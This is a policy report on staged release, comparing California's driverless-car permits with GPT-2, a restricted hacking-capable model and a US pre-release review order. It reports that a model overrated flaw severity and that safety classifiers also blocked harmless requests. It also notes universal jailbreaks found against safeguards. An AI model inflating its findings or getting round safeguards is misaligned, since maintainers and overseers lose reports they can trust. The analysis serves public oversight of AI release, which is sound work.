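By September 2026 Waymo was serving 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California alone (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The company had about 4,000 cars in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), which would mean doubling the fleet about every six months. The DMV took 20 months to turn its first draft of the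 2026 rules into final ones. At the planned rate, the fleet would grow about ninefold in that time.

Waymo has much better evidence of safety than Cruise had in 2023. Its researchers compare the crash rate of its cars with nobody at the wheel to that of human drivers on similar city streets, counting every crash regardless of who caused it. Their peer-reviewed study of about 56 million miles found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

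Waymo's later figures cover 271 million miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. The company reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 per cent. That implies three actual crashes, compared with about 58 expected. Because three is such a small count, chance could have affected the result, but the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 per cent if the human benchmark is right. The reduction in crashes with any injury is 82 per cent, which is based on far more crashes.

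The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, independently compared about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years. Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a reduction of 68 per cent, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo did not open to the public in Austin until 2025, so that result is probably based on few miles.

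These comparisons have limits. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, as Quartz (2026) notes, so the results may not apply to country roads or snow. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Unlike a human-driven car, an empty car has no occupant to injure, so comparing injuries somewhat overstates Waymo's safety advantage. This bias is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 82 per cent, especially since Waymo found an equal reduction in crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle involved. There is still little evidence on deaths.

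### How many miles a stage needs

Suppose a harm occurs at a rate of p per mile, independently from one mile to the next. The chance of driving n miles without seeing it is about e^(−pn). When n is 3/p, that chance is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. So a company that has driven 3/p miles without the harm can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below p.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated how far a company's driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so the cars would need to cover about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to do that.

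The same calculation gives much shorter times for more common harms. The first rate in the table is hypothetical. The second and third are the human rates from the insurers' study and Waymo's data, and the fourth is Cruise's estimate, in its 2023 recall notice, of how often a collision like the one on 2 October might recur.

| Harm | Rate to rule out | Miles needed without an event | Time for 100 cars |
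|---|---|---|---|
| Stalling in traffic | 1 per 10,000 miles | 30,000 | 12 hours |
| Police-reportable crash | 4.06 per million miles | 740,000 | 12 days |
| Serious-injury crash | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million | 8 months |
| Collision like Cruise's | 1 per 10 million to 1 per 100 million miles | 30 million to 300 million | 1.4 to 14 years |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million | 12.5 years |

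A small stage can therefore reveal common faults but not rare ones. Cruise had driven roughly five million driverless miles by October 2023. It estimated that a fleet had a 5 to 39 per cent chance of encountering the dragging fault in that distance. A trial that lasted longer but covered the same distance would most likely have missed it.

California's 50,000-mile requirement can screen out very bad software, but it cannot show that a car drives as safely as a person. A car that crashed ten times as often as a human driver would average about two police-reportable crashes over that distance, and would have a 13 per cent chance of having none. Waymo's fleet now covers 50,000 miles in a little over two hours.

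Waymo's 271 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure applies only if nobody dies. One death in a crash involving one of the cars, whoever was at fault, raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. The California State Assembly counted two deaths in crashes that driverless-car companies had reported to federal regulators since 2021. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the national rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

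Limiting a fleet's size reduces the number of people a rare fault hurts before somebody responds. In the second quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove roughly 180 miles a day each. At that rate, 300 cars, the most Cruise said it ran at once in San Francisco, would cover about 1.2 million miles in the 22 days between the collision and the suspension. Even if the dragging fault occurred once in 10 million miles, the chance of a second victim would be only about 11 per cent. With 20,000 cars, about eight more victims would be expected over the same 22 days. As a fleet grows, faults therefore need a faster response to keep the expected harm the same.

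The formula also assumes that each mile is an independent trial, which is not quite true of cars that share the same software. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more on 1,593 occasions. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one caller waited on hold for 53 minutes. A test with a few cars could have shown that the software has trouble with dead signals, but not that hundreds of stuck cars would overwhelm the staff assigned to help them.

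### The rules after Cruise

Until the DMV adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026, a company did not have to complete any set number of miles to move up a step. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* now also requires a company to get a new approval, with an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles, before it operates in a new area, on a new type of road, at different hours or at a top speed more than 15 miles an hour higher. The DMV cannot grant a driverless permit until 30 days after telling the public about the application.

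The most useful change is probably that the DMV can now impose penalties short of taking every car off the road. It can order a company to cut its fleet, shrink its area, reduce its hours, avoid certain weather or put a person back in the car. In August 2023, without this power, it had to ask Cruise to accept such a limit voluntarily. The restrictions can take effect immediately if the danger is imminent, and the DMV lifts them once it finds from the company's data that the problem is gone.

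Companies must now report crashes and stalled vehicles after deployment as well as during testing, so the California DMV no longer has to learn about stalled cars from social media. They must answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official's message. Police can also issue notices when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). But the rules set no specific penalty for a notice, and the company itself passes the notice on to the DMV.

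The CPUC is considering looser rules for companies that have already proved themselves. At present, a new entrant must attest to 30 days of driving in California before it carries passengers. Los Angeles's transport department wanted companies to repeat this step for some expansions, such as a move onto freeways. In *Track 1A Decision*, a proposal published in September, Baker (2026) sides with Waymo and its competitor Zoox, which argued that companies already operating have the necessary experience. The insurers' result for Austin is a reason for some caution, since a good record in three cities did not guarantee one in the fourth. But the DMV's 25,000-mile requirement already addresses part of that concern.

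### Lives lost to delay, and public trust

About 40,000 Americans die on the roads every year, and Waymo's supporters say that slow permits prolong the danger. These supporters include Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the National Federation of the Blind of California, whose members cannot drive. When its cars were driving four million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days, or one for every 4.6 million miles.

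The CPUC's latest review took 198 days from Waymo's application. Suppose it kept 500 cars off the road. Those cars would otherwise have driven about 18 million miles and, by this estimate, prevented about four serious-injury crashes. The true number is probably lower, because Waymo could have used the cars in other cities, and if nearly half of their miles were empty, not all of those miles would have replaced driving by people.

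*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves, used a model to compare allowing driverless cars once they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers with holding them back until they were nearly perfect. Earlier release saved more lives in almost every scenario, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands. This is a strong argument against demanding perfection but a weaker one against staged permits, because nobody can verify a 10 per cent improvement in the death rate without billions of miles of driving. A fleet that grows in steps supplies those miles while preventing some crashes.

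Trucks are a clearer example of a harmful delay. California banned driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds until April 2026 and fell well behind Texas and Arizona, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The ban gave regulators no experience with these vehicles on the state's own roads, so they learned little during it that they could not have learned from other states.

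Supporters of the staged permits reply that people will accept driverless cars only if they believe somebody is checking the cars. The California State Assembly's paper cites a 2026 poll in which 81 per cent of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61 per cent said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which campaigns for such requirements, commissioned the poll. In San Francisco, where people have lived with the cars for years, a University of California survey found that only 51 per cent of pedestrians and cyclists trusted them. The permits have evidently not produced much trust, though nobody knows how much people would have trusted the cars without them.

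The DMV's treatment of Waymo after Cruise's collision is better evidence. Because the DMV licensed each company separately, it could remove Cruise from the roads without stopping the rest of the industry. It approved Waymo's expansion into Los Angeles 79 days after removing Cruise.

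## Staged release of AI models: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

California could take Cruise's cars off the road once regulators judged them unsafe. A company that publishes an AI model cannot recall it, because anyone can copy the file and keep it. OpenAI faced this problem in 2019 and released a text generator called GPT-2 in four steps over nine months. In 2026 Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, by keeping the file private and choosing which organisations could use the model over the internet.

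### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI trained it on about eight million web pages. It could continue an opening sentence in the same style for several paragraphs, although it often repeated itself or went off topic. OpenAI built four versions with different numbers of parameters, the values a model adjusts as it learns, and released the smallest first.

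| Release date | Parameters |
|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million |
| 3 May 2019 | 355 million |
| 20 August 2019 | 774 million |
| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI feared that people would use the largest version of GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam, but said it did not know how likely this was. It released smaller, weaker versions first, and the gaps between releases gave researchers time to study them.

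Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues reported the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. Most of the measured gain therefore came with the versions released by August, and holding back the largest one gave readers very little protection. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing, and found that it could produce propaganda for each ideology.

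OpenAI also built a detector that recognised text from the largest version about 95 per cent of the time, but the company did not think this was accurate enough to rely on alone. If one article in a hundred were written by a machine, and the detector misclassified 5 per cent of both human and machine articles, about five of every six articles it flagged would have been written by people.

By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing GPT-2. By then, more than five groups had told OpenAI they had reproduced the model, and most kept their copies private. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced he would publish his, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy that they said anyone could reproduce for about $50,000 of computing.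 People could therefore download a copy for the last 75 days of the staged release, while OpenAI was still withholding its own version.

Many AI researchers had accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Anima Anandkumar, then at the chip company Nvidia, said it was spreading fear and making the research harder to reproduce. OpenAI had described the decision from the start as an experiment, and its defenders argued that the field needed to practise holding models back before it built a dangerous one. The critics were probably right about GPT-2 itself. The company Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI adopted staged releases of their own, but the practice lasted only until one capable team declined to take part.

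### Deadlines for fixing software

Software security already had a more developed way of holding back dangerous information. Someone who finds a security flaw can publish it, which helps attackers, or tell only the company that makes the software, which may then put off fixing it. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the company privately and publishes after a fixed time, whether or not a fix exists. This gives the company time to fix the flaw and a reason to do it quickly.

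The best-known deadline is 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has applied it since 2014. If the maker releases a fix within the 90 days, the team now keeps the technical details private for another 30 days so that people can install it. A maker that has nearly finished a fix can get 14 extra days. When attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days.

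In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline falls, but keeps the flaw itself secret. The change was meant for companies that build other people's software into their own products, such as phone makers, which are often slow to pass patches on to their customers.

Project Zero's own figures suggest that the deadlines work. Software makers fixed 93 per cent of the 376 flaws it reported from 2019 to 2021, and the average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. But there was no comparison group, and companies were spending more on security anyway. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) provided better evidence from the early 2000s, finding that once a flaw became public, the software's maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. They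 measured the effect of publication rather than of a deadline, but a deadline works through the threat of publication.

All this assumes that flaws arrive slowly enough for somebody to fix them.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, saying that it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

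An attacker must find a flaw and then develop an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to do something forbidden. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), explains that the ability to develop exploits worried the company most. Mythos Preview could combine several small footholds into a complete attack. For example, it linked several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take over the machine.

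Independent testers mostly agreed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared scores on about fifteen cybersecurity tests and called the model a major advance in exploit development. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

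The charge of publicity also returned when Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, wondered whether the project was largely marketing. The independent tests make it hard to dismiss the model's abilities as marketing, though they don't show whether the announcement was. The software developer Willison (2026) took the opposite view to Garrity in a post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

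### From fifty organisations to everyone

Anthropic first let 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, use the model for defence, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source software.

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a general release would have to wait for much stronger safeguards, which, as far as the company knew, no developer had yet built. A week later, Anthropic decided that it had built safeguards strong enough for a general release.

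On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same underlying model as a new restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, but with different safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers screened for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of caution, so they also caught harmless requests. They redirected requests in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

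Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from considering no safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. The restricted period had lasted 63 days. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch, so the safeguards may have been ready. Outside testers had also spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a way to defeat the safeguards across a wide range of requests, though the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Still, Anthropic itself judged whether its product met the condition for ending the restricted period.

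Access to the unrestricted version widened more slowly. In September Fable 5.1 was open to everyone, but Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October Anthropic replaced the single list of partners with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

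### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find two versions before. Outsiders cannot check most of this work, because companies repair their own software privately.

Open-source software is easier to track. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source code, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records an early version of that count.

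| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, reports increased by about 21 a day and patches by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers, the often volunteer developers who look after each project, would need nearly four years to deal with the reports already waiting.

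Anthropic checks many findings before reporting them, but people check flaws much more slowly than the models find them. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and judged 94 per cent of them real. That rate does not directly measure how many of the other 31,590 are real. The findings judged real also include flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers will probably never fix.

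VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 217 fixes, compared with 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the discrepancy to Anthropic's records. The 217 are entries with the status "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch, even if they never answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of how many flaws have been patched.

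VulnCheck's criticism of the reports themselves is stronger. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six as minor, with nine still to assess. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. At the end of October curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because it was receiving too many reports of all kinds. People must now report these flaws publicly, which removes the private waiting period.

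VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it attributed to Anthropic. This might mean that most of the flaws were unimportant, or that defenders had fixed them in time.

In June, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the full description, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Changing the description would change the code, so once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can check that it has not altered them (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). But a hash cannot show that a flaw is serious, and outsiders must still wait for the details.

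Large companies patch much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that used a less capable public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, mostly because they were repairing their own code. Small-scale searches can also do well. Cornelißen, who runs one, reports that maintainers fixed 80 per cent of its 120 findings. His team checks each finding and sends maintainers evidence they can reproduce.

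### How much the head start is worth

A restricted release gives defenders a head start of

H = T − D

where T is the time until others have the same capability without safeguards, and D is the time defenders need to find a flaw, patch it and get the patch installed. If H is negative, attackers get the capability while the flaw is still open.

Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which makes T about 8 to 14 months counting from 7 April. GPT-2's head start was about six months. The most worrying competitors are open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to run. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year, and in October 2025 that the average gap was about three months. Both estimates concern general ability and predate Mythos Preview, so the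 gap in hacking skill could be longer or shorter.

The first part of D is finding and confirming the flaw, which took many partners less than a month. Patching times vary far more. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) gave an average of two weeks for serious flaws, but that average could include only flaws already patched by then, presumably the quick ones. Later counts suggest a much longer time. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of the reports made by that date still had no known patch 164 days later. Some of those reports were mistaken or duplicated, and Anthropic may have missed some patches, but five months is a reasonable guess for patching in a slow project.

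Then people have to install the patch. The WannaCry malware spread around the world in May 2017 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched 59 days earlier. The table allows one month for finding the flaw and 45 days for installing the patch, which is the usual interval between releasing a patch and publishing the details. The columns give the head start in months for three values of T.

| Time taken to patch | Total time needed (D) | T = 3 months | T = 8 months | T = 14 months |
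|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 3 months | 0 | +5 | +11 |
| 90 days | 5.5 months | −2.5 | +2.5 | +8.5 |
| 164 days | 8 months | −5 | 0 | +6 |

If rivals need eight months to catch up, the head start for slow projects ends in early December 2026. If open-weight models are only three months behind, they caught up in July, before any project that took the full 90 days to patch had finished.

Even if the result is negative, the restriction still helps by delaying attackers, though not for long enough. Had Anthropic released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without safeguards, a slow project would have been exposed for eight months. With the restriction, and with rivals three months behind, it is exposed for five.

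Defenders gained time mainly on flaws that are hard to find or exploit, and may have had no head start on easy ones. In June, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several flaws despite its safeguards. The US government responded with export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic took both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws.

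Extending the restriction would help less than the table implies if maintainers keep receiving reports faster than they can patch them. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. The company now says it will agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. But for flaws reported from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens maintainers' deadlines from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for others. Maintainers can get a 14-day extension if they are making progress.

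A project that met the 30-day deadline and had its patch installed within another 30 days would need about three months, including the month to find the flaw, and would be no worse off than the quickest projects in the table. If a project lacked the staff to do this, its flaw would be published while still unpatched. Arora's findings suggest that the pressure will speed up some patches, but his data came from a time when maintainers were not facing thousands of machine-generated reports.

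Once a developer releases the weights of a comparable model, it cannot take them back. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of an order, and it can retrain a classifier when somebody finds a way around it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot reach the copies on other people's computers, and users can remove the model's safeguards by training it further. Defenders therefore have to plan for the date of the first such release, even if most AI companies are careful.

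### Who gets to go first

Anthropic decided which organisations could protect themselves first, and most of the original named partners were among the world's richest technology companies. A small hospital or a software company in a poor country had to wait. The skills used to repair a company's own code can also reveal weaknesses in a competitor's or a foreign government's code. The think tank IFP also warns that AI companies could gain large advantages in cyber operations or persuasion if their internal models get far ahead of the public ones, though it calls this risk speculative.

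Anthropic's main reply is that the benefits reach people who never had access to the model. When Microsoft fixes Windows or volunteers fix Linux, everyone who installs the patch is safer. Anthropic chose many of the later partners because an attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. In October it also began offering free scans to any open-source project that asks (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026).

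This is a good reason to start with the makers of widely used software. But starting there is less helpful to an organisation that wrote its own, such as a hospital with a custom records system, because other companies' patches won't fix it. Anthropic itself has said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools, roughly a thousand times the number it had given access by June.

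The other difficulty is that a private company chose who got access first. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually run such projects, which would partly answer the objection. But setting one up takes time, and the head start would shrink while its members argued over whom to admit.

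## The US 30-day review window and the staggered release of GPT-5.6

Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview on its own. Two months later, on 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order giving the US government a role in such choices. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), invites AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release.

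### What the order asks for

The executive order gave several federal agencies 60 days to set up two things. The first is a classified test of how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model is covered after consulting other security officials and the president's science adviser.

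The second is a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is still developing is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

The order also addresses problems that Anthropic ran into with Mythos Preview. Agencies are to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. A Treasury-led clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

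The threshold concerns hacking alone, so a model that is dangerous in some other way could fall below it. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people with dangerous biology, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, but that finding would not put a model over the threshold.

In May, the White House had already invited AI executives to the signing of a similar order when it abruptly postponed the event, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model. The final order cut this to 30 without explanation, though a shorter wait fits the pledge in its opening section not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months,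 it grows by about 21 per cent in 30 days and 77 per cent in 90, so a model held for 90 days could be noticeably dated by the time it came out.

### How long a model could wait

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe the window as 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on the steps before and after.

| Step | Who decides | Time limit in the order |
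|---|---|---|
| Hacking test and decision on coverage | Director of the NSA | None |
| Government access | Developer and government | Up to 30 days before release to partners |
| Early access for trusted partners | Developer and government | None |
| Public release | Developer | None |

Suppose the NSA takes two weeks after the end of training to decide that a model is covered, the government uses its full 30 days, and the partners then have exclusive access for 13 days, as they did with GPT-5.6. The public would get the model 57 days after training ended. If partner access instead lasted 63 days, the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, the total would be 107 days.

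Some of that time would add no delay, because developers already test their models between training and release, and the NSA can decide on coverage during training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks, private testers began attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards on 3 June, 23 days before its first limited release. If a 30-day government review had also started on 3 June, it would have delayed that release by only a week.

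### Thirteen days with about twenty customers

GPT-5.6 was ready before the framework. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that the company would release the model first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also reportedly called Altman to warn him against releasing the model publicly without prior approval, according to Techopedia.

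OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations on 26 June. It sent officials the names of prospective customers and the officials gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. Altman's memo to employees, quoted by Quartz (2026), described the government as approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's public account, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), was milder and mentioned only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI added that it had agreed to the process because this seemed the quickest way to a broad release, but that it should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders against cyberattacks.

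The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI permission for the wider release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

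Tests gave mixed evidence of how dangerous the model was. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three versions, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, in 2 of 10. But the security company Irregular found Sol's hacking skills equal to GPT-5.5's or only slightly better. In OpenAI's own tests on well-defended software, including web browsers, Sol found promising flaws but could not build a complete working attack.

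On one test of exploit development, Sol was about as good as Mythos Preview. By 9 July, Anthropic's partners had already had Mythos Preview for 93 days. Another 13 days therefore added little to the defenders' head start, though they gave people more time to test GPT-5.6's safeguards.

### What changed before the general release

OpenAI published one system card when the preview began and another at the general release. In the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient "for the preview period", and by July it judged them sufficient for release to everyone.

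The July card adds the results of outside attacks on the safeguards. Four private groups had tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with everything they found before launch. The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

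So outside testing changed the product, but it is unclear how much of the change came from the 13-day preview, since the private tests began three weeks before it. Roytburg and Nolan reported that OpenAI had also planned two more weeks of human testing before the launch, so some of the wait may have been necessary anyway. On a difficult test set, the systems that detect dangerous hacking content caught 81.6 per cent of it in June and 80.6 per cent in July, though a fix for one particular jailbreak would not necessarily show up in that test.

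The July card's chapter on safeguards credits the private groups and the British institute but does not attribute any fixes to CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing, or OpenAI may not have disclosed what CAISI found. CAISI's results are not public, nor are the names of the first 20 or so customers or officials' reasons for accepting them.

More is known about the government's part in the return of Anthropic's Fable 5, which the company took offline in June. Techopedia reports that Anthropic retrained a classifier to block the technique that had worried officials, and that CAISI checked that it stopped more than 99 per cent of attempts. Officials had a specific fault to test for, and the restriction ended after Anthropic fixed it. No comparable condition for ending the GPT-5.6 preview is public.

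### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials briefed a wider group on it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were due to attend, Semafor reported, and Nvidia, which makes AI chips, sent staff. Microsoft also reviewed the framework that day, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Attending a briefing does not commit a company to take part, and the White House would not say when companies would start using the framework.

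It also decided not to publish the document, although the order classifies only the hacking test and its threshold. An official told Axios that the White House would not share a document with everyone merely because it was unclassified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or who was allowed to read it. They therefore cannot tell which later models have gone through the process, or whether any company has declined.

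Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect.

### Could a company refuse?

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime for AI since Mythos Preview. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor" regime. The White House replies that the order rules out compulsory licensing and that companies alone decide when to release a model.

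The text of the order is weaker than that reply implies. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement. A later section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the export controls that had forced Anthropic's models off the market two weeks before GPT-5.6's preview. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had just seen the government use those powers against a competitor.

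On paper, the review resembles the FDA's 30-day wait before a first human trial, since the company may go ahead if officials say nothing. However, the FDA can impose a hold, and the order creates no such power. In practice, OpenAI waited for a positive answer, as a drug company must before it sells a medicine, but a drug company, unlike OpenAI, knows the legal standard its evidence has to meet.

### Hidden criteria and favouritism

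Critics of the GPT-5.6 preview objected that it had no published criteria and no appeal, so officials could favour one company over another and no one could prove it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the criteria, the trusted partners and the participating companies are also secret under the framework. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the government's tests are any good. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued for relying on verifiable evidence about AI rather than trust in institutions.

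The government has a reasonable case for keeping the test itself secret. Developers who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a detailed list of hacking tasks might help attackers. These reasons do not apply to the procedure. The government could publish the deadlines, the grounds for choosing partners and a way to appeal without revealing any test questions.

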